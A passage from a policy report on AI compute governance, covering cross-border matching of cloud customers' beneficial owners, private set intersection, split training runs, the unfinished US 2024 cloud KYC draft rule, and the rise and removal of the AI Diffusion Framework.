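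The next step is to recognise them as one customer. Their names, addresses and bank accounts differ, but the customer checks should have recorded the same person as beneficial owner of both. A's and B's offices each hold that person's name, date of birth, nationality and passport number. When the offices compare these identifiers, they find the match, add the two totals and ask the providers for more information.

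One investor can control two unrelated companies, so a match does not prove that there was a single training run. Heavy data traffic between the two sites would be stronger evidence. The method will also miss some cases, because an owner with two nationalities might show a different passport in each country, and names can be spelled differently in different alphabets. A developer could also use a nominee, who holds the shares on another person's behalf. FATF's figures on beneficial ownership suggest that many countries would fail to find the real owner. In January 2024, the United States began requiring companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

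### Comparing lists without revealing them

The offices may not want to exchange full lists of large customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Private set intersection would let them find the shared owner without doing so. In one common version, both offices use the same public rule to turn each identifier into a number, h. They also agree on a large prime number, p. A's office chooses a secret power, a, and B's office chooses another, b. Each raises its numbers to its secret power, divides by p and sends the other only the remainders. Each then applies its own secret power to what it has received. The order of the two powers makes no difference:

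(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a (mod p)

An owner on both lists therefore produces the same final number on both sides.

For example, suppose p is 23, a is 4, b is 5, and the shared owner's identifier becomes 3. A's office calculates 3^4 = 81 and sends the remainder, 12. B's office calculates 3^5 = 243 and sends the remainder, 13. B's office then raises 12 to the power of 5, and A's raises 13 to the power of 4. Both get a remainder of 18, so the offices have found a match. If an owner is only on A's list and their identifier becomes 2, the final result is 6, which matches nothing.

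In practice the prime would be hundreds of digits long, and B's office could not feasibly work out who the unmatched owners on A's list are. Scrambling the passport numbers with a public code would be much weaker, because they are short enough for a computer to try them all. Another version of the method also adds up figures attached to the matches, so the offices could learn the shared owner's combined FLOP total.

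Tax and criminal investigation units already use a related technique. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) describes FCInet, a system through which they send each other "filters" based on data such as the names and dates of birth of people under investigation. They send these filters without waiting for a request, as participants in a compute scheme would need to.

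Private set intersection cannot correct a false identity. A government could also misuse it by adding the names of dissidents or foreign officials to its own list to see whether they appear on the other government's list. To prevent this, the offices would need proof that every entry came from a provider's records. If only a handful of customers were large enough to be listed, governments that trust each other might find it simpler to exchange the names.

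### Can developers split a large training run?

In 2023, Egan and Heim noted that developers prefer one large cluster because the chips need to exchange data quickly. If large runs require a single cluster, splitting them between countries may not be a serious risk.

This argument does not apply to a developer who trains on 50,000 chips in A for 30 days and then on 50,000 in B for the next 30. Each stage runs in one cluster, and only a file moves between them. Even a 16-terabyte file for a very large model would transfer in under four hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The FLOP totals in A and B would be the same as in the first example.

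Training at both sites at once is harder, but it has become more practical since 2023. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, although the distances between them are not public. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their updates. Newer methods reduce communication between sites by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups have used them to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections.

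Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a far larger run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, divided among 23 hypothetical sites in the eastern United States and linked by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most. In a real test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

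This does not show that a customer could secretly do the same with rented chips. Epoch AI's design relies on dedicated fibre with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, which would be hard to hide. The companies building such links mostly own the data centres at both ends. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an industry analyst said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites. A company that trains across its own sites can add up the total itself. Epoch AI also expects developers to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power.

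Someone trying to evade the rules would more likely use the low-communication methods. The sites training INTELLECT-1, which a start-up trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A trillion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers would take about 27 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so it could just fit into that gap. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated the method at close to that scale, and they were unsure whether it could match conventional training. They also warned that a developer could delay synchronisation to disguise the traffic pattern.

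Splitting a run therefore looks feasible, especially in sequence, so the supposed need for one cluster is a weak reason not to compare records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a much broader objection from a researcher named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is only a form of distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. The paper adds that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Kryś and colleagues reply that these methods reduce the need for fast connections but not for chips. A developer who wants 10^26 FLOP must still rent tens of thousands of chips, which leaves billing records.

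### Where the comparison with banking fails

FATF has power over countries because their banks need accounts at foreign banks and access to international payment systems to send money abroad. When FATF lists a country, foreign banks check its payments more closely or stop handling them. Businesses there lose money and press their government to comply.

Once a data centre has chips and electricity, it can train a model without help from any other data centre, and the result is a file that the customer can copy. If a compute body blacklisted a host country, the chips already there would keep working. Members could refuse to sell the country more chips, as in the "club" proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud*, but this would affect the country only when it wanted to expand or replace its machines. That could be years later, by which time it might have another supplier.

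The threat of exclusion from members' markets would work better on companies than on countries. A provider with sites in many countries wants to keep its access to those markets, so members could threaten to exclude it if any of its sites failed to check customers. A state-owned provider that mainly serves its own country and a few foreign customers would have much less to lose.

Record-keeping also differs between banking and cloud computing. A payment between two banks leaves a record at each, which investigators can compare, while a cloud rental usually leaves a record with only one provider. If that provider falsifies the record, no counterpart abroad has a copy to check it against. Inspectors would have to compare the provider's records with its electricity use or the number of chips it has bought.

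### Proposals for a global body

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions FATF only in passing, as an example of coordination between national authorities. Its main models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Egan and Heim wanted governments to know who was training large models, whereas this paper proposes a "pause button" that could stop dangerous training runs everywhere. It argues that voluntary rules are too weak for this because countries and companies have so much to gain from breaking them.

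Besides customer checks, under the plan chip-makers would report their output to an international registry, and each powerful chip would have an identifier that stays with it when it changes hands. Inspectors could use the registry to look for chips that no provider had declared, which would help with data centres that operate alone. Member states could request surprise inspections. A council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would decide which chips need export approval and how many each class of buyer may have. Providers would also check customers against the UN Security Council's sanctions list.

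Countries would get access to the technology in return for accepting inspections, as they do under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 members, but it did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and building nuclear weapons. The paper acknowledges this and still calls the treaty the best model available.

A global body would also include China, whose compute office would receive reports about Chinese companies and could ask for records about others. In an allied scheme, governments share records partly to find Chinese companies that rent chips. The United States could hardly use the same exchange both to enforce export controls against China and to build trust with it. An allied body would leave out the country with the second-largest AI industry, but it could begin sooner, because a global body would have to wait until the United States and China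 both wanted one.

### Forums that could have hosted a scheme

Several international groups already deal with AI or sensitive technology, but the main documents of the four most obvious candidates do not set out a scheme for checking customers.

The G7, which created FATF, would be the natural founder of an equivalent body for compute. In October 2023, the month Egan and Heim published their plan, the G7 issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The code lists voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing their systems and reporting on their risks. The OECD later began collecting reports from developers on how they apply it. The code has no provision for compute providers to identify their customers or report training runs, so it gives governments no independent check on what developers tell them.

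The Wassenaar Arrangement has more relevant procedures. Its 42 member countries agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods, and each controls exports through its own law. Members also tell one another about certain export licences they have refused. But like the older US export rules, the lists don't cover chip rentals. Members would have to agree unanimously to extend the arrangement to remote access, so Russia, which is a member, could block the change.

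The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, brings together government bodies that study and test AI models. Its founding mission statement covers research, testing, common guidance and help for countries with less expertise. Most of the institutes cannot demand records from companies. They could advise on how to estimate the size of a training run, but they would not be well suited to collecting customers' names and passport numbers.

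Pax Silica, a US-led group on the AI supply chain, has the most suitable purpose. Its December 2025 declaration sets general aims of protecting sensitive technology from countries of concern and building trusted infrastructure, including data centres. It does not require members to make their compute providers verify customers or create a channel for sharing training-run reports. Japan, where Tencent rented its chips, and Singapore were among the early members, and some Gulf states joined later, so a side agreement within the group could cover several important host countries. Members would first need national laws that make providers collect the records. The United States had drafted a rule in January 2024 that others could have copied.

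## The US draft rule of January 2024: the text that other countries could have copied

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making American cloud companies verify every foreign customer and report those who trained certain large AI models. The draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), fills 38 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and sets out deadlines, records and penalties in enough detail for another country to adapt.

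### From hackers to AI models

The draft grew out of an effort to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. A hacker can rent a server briefly, attack American targets from it and move to another before investigators learn who rented the first. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not track their customers' identities. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required Commerce to make IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. His national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), said the order closed a "security loophole" in American cloud services.

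The Department of Commerce took three years to produce a draft. In September 2021, it asked for ideas in an advance notice with the same title as the later draft, and received 21 comments (Department of Commerce, 2021). In October 2023, before Commerce had made a formal proposal, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the task to AI. Commerce also had to require providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and require providers' foreign resellers to check their own customers' identities.

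Both orders drew on the president's emergency economic powers, so Commerce could regulate cloud rentals without first deciding whether renting out a chip counts as an export. BIS had said in 2009 that it does not. But the declared emergency concerned cyberattacks, which limited what the AI reports could cover. If a foreign customer had trained a model that could help design a pathogen but was no use to hackers, the rule would not have required a report.

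### Checking customers

Each provider would have needed a written "customer identification programme". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect:

- the customer's full legal name, or every name under which a company does business
- an address, the places where the customer will use the service and, for a company, the country of incorporation
- the names of the beneficial owners
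- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a virtual currency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider could have confirmed these details with or without documents, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would also have had to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. BIS left out national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted to include, because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

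Unlike Egan and Heim's full check, these duties applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. They also covered services such as proxies and content delivery networks, which have little to do with training AI. A foreign student renting one small server would have gone through the same basic procedure as a company renting 10,000 chips. That makes sense for catching hackers, who need few machines, but a scheme for AI could be far narrower.

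The draft exempted American customers whose beneficial owners were all American. A provider would therefore have had to find out who owned each company that claimed to be American. The draft defined a beneficial owner the same way Egan and Heim did, so a foreign developer could not have avoided the check just by setting up a company in Delaware.

Providers would have had to certify their programmes to Commerce every year. The first certificate would have described the provider's tools for verifying customers and detecting large training runs, listed its foreign resellers and given details of any foreign accounts it had not verified. Commerce could have demanded a copy of the programme within ten days, assessed the provider's compliance and requested an audit.

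The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $36 million rental of 10,000 H100s for a month, the maximum would be $72 million. Deliberate violations could lead to up to $1 million in fines and 20 years in prison.

### Reporting foreign training runs

A provider would have had 15 days to report a deal that "results or could result" in a foreign customer training a covered model. If the provider learned of the customer's plans later, the 15 days would have started then. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected the finished model against theft, and any serious security incidents in the previous four years.

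Much of this information is not in a provider's billing records. The provider would have to ask the customer about security and could do little to check the answer. BIS estimated that an average report would take 20 minutes to complete, which seems low for a form that covers four years of another company's security incidents.

BIS gave examples of reportable deals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. The deal is reportable if the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. In another, a planned model is too limited to report at first, but the duty to report begins when the provider learns during training that the model will be more capable than expected.

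The draft left open how large a model had to be for the rule to cover it. Biden's order had used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but BIS left the technical conditions to later "interpretive rules", which it could update as the technology changed. As a result, providers and foreign governments could not tell from the draft which training runs it would cover.

### Blocking customers and exempting providers

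The draft would also have let Commerce impose "special measures" requiring providers to refuse or restrict accounts. Commerce could have used them against a foreign person or company with a pattern of obtaining or reselling American cloud services for cyberattacks. It could also have used them against a whole country where a significant number of people did so, and barred anyone located there from opening an account.

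Before using this power, the commerce secretary would have consulted other departments and weighed the harm to legitimate business. In judging a country, the secretary would have considered whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how helpful it had been in past investigations. These criteria would have favoured most allies, but the draft did not rule out measures against them.

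A measure would have lasted up to a year and could have been renewed, and providers would have had 180 days to comply. This is slow for dealing with hackers who, as BIS noted, move quickly between servers. The power would have been more useful as a threat to resellers and to governments that tolerated them. For AI, the draft was mainly a reporting scheme, because the power depended on evidence of cyberattacks and Commerce could not have used it against a foreign company merely for training a very large model.

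A provider could have been exempted from the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and stop abuse of its services. In deciding whether to approve a programme, Commerce would have considered whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared threat data with other companies through a consortium. An exempt provider would still have had to file training-run reports on its foreign AI customers.

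### What the draft meant for allied companies

Every customer who was not American counted as foreign, so a Canadian start-up would have faced the same checks as a Chinese one. The draft offered no exemption for countries with matching rules, so passing a similar law would not have freed an ally's companies from the American requirements. Commerce could exempt a particular provider, reseller or type of customer, but only for good security practices.

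Allied resellers would have had to run the same identification programme as American providers. If a reseller failed to do so and did not correct the problem, its American supplier would have had to end the relationship within 30 days of learning this. The supplier would have enforced the requirement without involvement from the reseller's own government.

Suppose a German start-up trains a covered model on an American service that it rents through a French reseller. The reseller would have 15 days to report the start-up to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the deal. A month-long run that began immediately could be over by then. The draft did not provide for telling the French or German government, whereas *Governing Through the Cloud* later proposed reporting to the customer's own government.

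The arrangement would also have put the reseller at a commercial disadvantage, because the reseller would have had to give its supplier the name, payment details and training plans of one of its best customers. The supplier might be competing for that customer or developing rival models.

BIS limited the rule's reach abroad. After companies objected in 2021, it said that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as an American provider. The subsidiary's customers might have escaped the checks, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's services could have counted as a foreign reseller. The draft also did not apply to foreign companies renting out their own chips in their own countries. A Japanese provider with a data centre full of Nvidia chips would have had no duties under it, and a German start-up that wanted to avoid the reporting could have used that provider.

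BIS estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services. It counted 25 providers at the low end and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers at the high end. Neither figure includes what foreign resellers would have spent on their own programmes. BIS could not say how many foreign resellers there were because providers keep that information confidential.

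### The objections

BIS had received 522 submissions when the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters wanted BIS to drop the disclosure duties, and others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, wrote that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm businesses, users' privacy and ultimately national security.

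One of the most detailed criticisms is *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. ITIF argued that law-abiding foreign customers might switch to non-American providers to avoid the rule. The argument is most convincing for ordinary cloud customers, who can move more easily than large AI developers. Matching rules in other countries would weaken it further, but BIS could not point to a commitment from any ally.

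ITIF warned that providers would accumulate scans of identity documents that hackers would try to steal. The draft partly addressed this concern by letting providers verify customers without documents and requiring them to protect their records, for example with encryption. ITIF also argued that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids providers to give customer records to the government without a warrant, consent or another recognised exception. Better security does not address that objection, because the rule would require providers to send training-run reports to the government.

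ITIF, an American critic of the rule, predicted that the European Union would oppose it as another way for the US government to get Europeans' data. Companies had already raised the conflict with EU privacy law in 2021. BIS replied in the draft that the information was either not legally protected or covered by exemptions. It did not say which exemption would apply to which record, which an ally's data-protection authority would have needed to know.

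The feasibility objections are stronger. Hackers use stolen cards, false identities and hijacked accounts, and ITIF doubted that identity checks would stop a patient, state-backed group. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed inside some American networks for at least five years. ITIF also noted that providers would have to check documents by hand, in many languages, for customers they never meet. BIS had allowed an average of 20 minutes per customer for identification, verification and record-keeping.

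These problems matter less for large AI customers. A stolen credit card would not cover a $36 million bill, and a provider can justify spending days investigating a customer of that size. Shell companies remain a risk, but officials could investigate the doubtful cases themselves, as Egan and Heim had suggested. A rule limited to these customers would have avoided most of ITIF's practical objections while keeping the part that concerned AI.

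ITIF also questioned the comparison with banks' reports of suspicious transactions, arguing that a bank can see a payment but a cloud provider generally cannot see what a customer is doing. This is a good argument against expecting providers to recognise a cyberattack, but it is less persuasive for training runs, where the number of chips is informative by itself. ITIF added that a threshold treats large users as suspects and that malicious users would stay just below it. A report need not imply suspicion, but the draft suggested that it did by presenting the duty to report as a defence against hackers.

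ITIF instead proposed exempting providers with good security records and imposing extra duties only on those that failed to address abuse. It also wanted the United States and like-minded countries to remove legal barriers to sharing information about attacks. These measures might work better against hackers, but governments would not learn from them who was training large models.

### What happened to the rule

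Akin Gump had expected BIS to issue a final rule. Instead, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an alert by the law firm Wiley. This removed the basis for the AI part of the draft but left Trump's 2021 order in place.

| Part of the draft | Executive order behind it | Position after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | 2021 | Commerce could still finish them |
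| Special measures | 2021 | Commerce could still finish them |
| Checks by foreign resellers | Mainly 2023 | Main basis gone, although the 2021 order also covers customers who sublet |
| Training-run reports | 2023 | Specific basis gone |

In March 2025, the White House (2025) still listed the 2021 order among the steps taken under the cyber emergency. The list also included the relevant parts of the 2023 order, so it was a history of the emergency and does not show that the AI provisions survived.

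Commerce has apparently neither finished the rule nor formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In February 2026, FR Tracker, a website that pairs draft rules with their final versions, showed no final version of the rule. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not include the rule in a selective list of those that Commerce planned, completed or withdrew in 2025. The list includes a planned rule on cloud services from companies controlled by foreign adversaries, but that rule concerns the supplier's security rather than the customer's identity.

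Commerce could in principle revive the identity checks under the 2021 order. It would probably need a new executive order or a law from Congress to bring back the training-run reports. The remote-access rule of November 2026 used export controls instead.

### If an ally had copied the text

If Japan had passed the draft as its own law, with "Japanese" in place of "American", the Japanese provider in the 2025 Tencent deal would have had to verify Tencent's identity and report any covered training run. The American draft would not have applied to the deal if the provider was renting out its own chips. A copy of the rule could therefore have been more useful than the original for finding Chinese customers in allied countries.

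But if Japan had copied the rule, it would not have received reports on Japanese companies training large models at home, because only foreign customers triggered a report. If Britain had copied it too, a British company training in Japan would have been reported to Japan but not to Britain. Each government would have needed an agreement with the others to learn about its own companies' training abroad. Biden's order covered American developers through a separate reporting duty, which an ally would also have had to copy to get reports on its own developers.

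The draft rule looked affordable to administer. BIS expected to review 500 notifications, with two officials each spending ten hours on every notification. That is 10,000 hours of work, or about five full-time staff. At the hourly rate BIS used, this would cost about $1.02 million, although the draft gives a total of $409,200. A smaller country would have fewer providers to supervise, but it would still need people who understood both company ownership and AI hardware.

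Timing was a greater obstacle. In 2024, an ally could have copied the identity checks, but it would have had to choose its own threshold for reporting training runs and perhaps change it once Commerce published one. After January 2025, the United States no longer had an active plan for training-run reports that an ally could match. Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union had imposed the same duties on its compute providers. A government that went first would have put its own providers at a disadvantage against American companies that still had no such duties, the same competitive problem Egan and Heim had feared for the United States.

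## Customer checks as a condition of buying US chips, 2024 to 2026

When a chip sale to a data centre abroad needs a US export licence, BIS can also make customer checks a condition of approval. The operator accepts the checks to get the chips, so the host country's parliament does not have to pass a law. This approach also avoids an obstacle BIS created in 2009, when it decided that renting out computing power was not an export. Selling chips is an export, so BIS can demand a promise about later rentals before it allows the sale.

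### The Data Center Validated End User programme

BIS published terms of this kind for AI data centres on 2 October 2024, eight months after its draft rule on cloud customers. Its validated end user programme approves buyers in advance, so exporters can ship to them without a new licence for each order. The programme had previously covered buyers in China and India. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened a version of the programme to data centres in other countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. Unlike the draft rule, the expansion took effect immediately.

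An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it. It also had to describe its dealings with anyone on the US sanctions and export-control lists, how it managed its cloud tenants' access, and how much compute its various uses would require. After approval, it would report twice a year on the chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were.

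A validated data centre had to list every customer in its reports, including those who trained nothing, whereas the draft rule required a provider to report only foreign customers who trained certain large models. But the data centre did not have to report a training run within a set number of days, so BIS might have learned of one six months late.

The applicant also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who would look for misuse of computing power as well as missing chips. BIS would set further conditions in each approval letter, such as keeping out people who work for countries of concern, and not supplying those countries or their companies with computing power above thresholds that the rule did not specify.

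Before approving a data centre, US officials would also consider the host country's export controls and whether its government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A company that wanted validated status therefore needed the host government to talk to the Commerce and State Departments. BIS did not specify what the assurances had to contain, and none of these conditions required the host country to make its compute providers verify customers.

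### The AI Diffusion Framework

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the approach worldwide. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer, the destination and the number of chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

The Framework divided countries into three groups. The favoured group was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said that their governments had measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and that their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. The most restricted group was China,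 Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which stayed under the strict existing rules on chips. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates, formed a middle group.

BIS was most concerned about closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Framework exempted models with public weights and any closed model less capable than the best public one. Below, "restricted models" means the remaining closed models, and "outsiders" means customers with a headquarters or parent company outside the favoured group.

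| Buyer | Limit on chips | Terms on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Company from a favoured country, buying for use within the group | None | Promise not to rent out the chips to outsiders for training restricted models |
| Small buyer anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries and Macau | 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) | Only the general bans on certain uses and users |
| Other buyer in the middle group, with a licence | Share of a national quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | None set in advance |
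| "National" validated end user | 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | Customer list; no training of restricted models for outsiders, or for anyone in a middle-group country |
| "Universal" validated end user, open only to companies from the favoured group | At most 25 per cent of its computing power outside the group, and 7 per cent in any one country there | Same limits on training, but no customer list |

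### What operators had to know about their customers

A buyer in a favoured country would sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training restricted models, without BIS's permission. The exporter would have to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of at least 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could complete a restricted training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months.

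BIS would have learned which companies held the most chips, but not who was renting them. The certificate contained no customer names, and the Framework set no method for verifying customers. The promise implied some identity check, since an operator could not keep it without knowing where a customer and its parent company were headquartered.

The operator would also have needed to know what the customer was using the chips for. In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the promise as covering access "sufficient to train" a restricted model, which an operator can judge from the number of chips and the hours of use. But the regulation itself covered access "for training" such a model, which depends on the customer's purpose and is much harder for an operator to establish.

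The promise would have covered Tencent's 2025 rental of 15,000 B200 chips in Japan if the Japanese operator had bought them under the Framework. The chips have a combined TPP of about 540 million, more than twice the reporting level. The operator would have needed BIS's permission before letting Tencent train a restricted model on them. Tencent could still have used the chips to train smaller models or run existing ones, and arguably to train a large model that it intended to publish. BIS was not enforcing the Framework by the time of the deal.

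Validated operators faced stricter terms. They could not train a restricted model for an outsider "in whole or in part", so a developer could not evade the ban by splitting a run between two operators. They had to keep checking their users, store the records for five years and show them to BIS on request.

But the Framework required less information about customers than the October 2024 programme had. The twice-yearly reports no longer had to explain how operators used their computing power, and only national validated end users had to list their customers. An American or Japanese company with universal status could have run a large data centre in Malaysia without regularly telling BIS who rented it, while a Malaysian company with national status would have had to submit its customer list every January and July.

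In the Framework, BIS also added a warning sign to its compliance guidance for providers inside the United States that help train a restricted model for an outsider's American subsidiary. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to send the finished model abroad and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. BIS might otherwise treat the provider as having assisted an illegal export. The guidance covered a small part of what the unfinished draft rule would have required, and it applied to customers that were legally American.

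### An offer to governments in the middle group

The Framework contained the closest thing so far to a bargain in which a country gets more chips in return for its own safeguards. If a government committed to protecting advanced chips in line with US security interests, BIS could raise the country's quota by up to 100 per cent, to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. BIS would then add the country to a published list, which was empty when the rule came out. A company that wanted to buy beyond the quota could name officials in its own government for BIS to contact, which gave buyers a reason to get their governments to negotiate with BIS.

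National validated status was worth much more because it gave a company its own chip allowance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sold to a validated company would not count against the country's quota. By 2027, one validated company could have held the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in a single country, more than three times the doubled quota for all the country's unvalidated buyers combined. Several companies could hold the status in the same country. The status required an arrangement between the two governments, and a company could lose it if either government withdrew.

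BIS did not say what a government had to do to earn these large rewards beyond giving suitable assurances. In negotiations, it could have asked for a national KYC law or accepted only promises about smuggling and physical security. BIS abandoned the Framework before companies had to comply, so it never became clear what it would have required.

### The objections and the defence

The European Commission objected as soon as the Framework appeared. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, although the EU is a single market. A Polish data centre would have needed a licence or validated status for an order that a German one could have placed after signing a certificate. The Commission argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

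Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft, the largest cloud company to have publicly supported customer checks, warned in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American chips. It wanted to remove the quotas on sales but keep the security standards for data centres.

BIS had defended the worldwide licence in the rule itself. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and BIS argued that a requirement limited to a few countries would keep missing these purchases. With a worldwide requirement, the US government could see where chips went and who used them. BIS also argued that most customers would hardly notice the rule, because small orders needed no licence and people in any country could still use advanced models over the internet.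 It set the allowances for national validated companies about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

The AI developer Anthropic supported the Framework too. In April 2025 it asked the government to keep the system but let middle-group countries with strong data-centre security obtain more chips through agreements between governments. It also wanted to lower the limit on purchases without a licence, because smugglers could combine many small orders.

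Microsoft's warning about China was weaker in the short term than it sounded, if Egan was right that China could not meet its own demand for AI chips. The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. The US put countries in the middle group based on its judgement of their governments, and BIS published no test that a country could pass to move up. This seriously weakened the rule as a way to spread customer checks, because Poland could have adopted a strict KYC law and still had no assurance of joining Germany in the higher group.

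### From non-enforcement to removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration dropped the Framework. According to Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks, BIS called the Framework's requirements "burdensome" and issued three guidance documents aimed more narrowly at China's access to chips. BIS also said the Framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

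BIS did this by press release and left the text in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the release announced a planned rescission and replacement, and companies had to judge the risk themselves in the meantime. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was a rule. The Framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) came out. A data centre in Poland could therefore buy chips without the licence that the published regulations still required.

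The pause did not help Chinese companies abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had suspended only the requirements based on destination, so the older licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still applied.

BIS did not issue the promised replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said the administration would share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries". The firm thought new restrictions might also give the United States leverage in trade negotiations. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review, then withdrew it about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action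 Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government's promise, in its regulatory agenda, of a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. BIS did not publish the text, so it was not publicly known whether the rule contained customer checks.

The worldwide licence requirement formally ended on 19 November 2026. The rule that introduced the new controls on remote access replaced it with the earlier requirements for particular groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster describe. No country had used the offer of a larger quota in return for government assurances before it ended.

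### The AI Action Plan and the American AI Exports Program

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends that the United States persuade allies to adopt matching export controls and "AI protection systems". If allies sell China what American companies may not, the plan suggests using tariffs and the rule that extends US export controls to foreign products made with American technology. It recommends agreements among small groups of countries over relying only on treaty bodies.

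This could have allowed for a parallel national scheme, since a duty to identify cloud customers would fit naturally in a matching protection system, but the plan does not mention one. It suggests using location features in chips to check whether they have reached a country of concern, which would detect a smuggled chip but not a Chinese customer renting a legal one in Japan. The plan also calls for companies that make synthetic DNA to verify their customers. The administration therefore accepted KYC for a technology that could be misused to make pathogens but did not apply it to large-scale computing.

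President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on the same day. The order requires the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for sale abroad, including chips, data centres, models and security measures. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Each proposal must identify who will own and operate the data centres, and must comply with US export controls and policies on end users.

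The order adds no customer checks beyond what the export rules require, and BIS had already stopped enforcing the Framework's rental promise when Trump signed the order. Commerce could still make such checks a condition of support, but that would bind only the companies in the package, not their competitors in the same country. Separately, the administration negotiated customer terms in its chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

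### The January 2026 rule for sales to China

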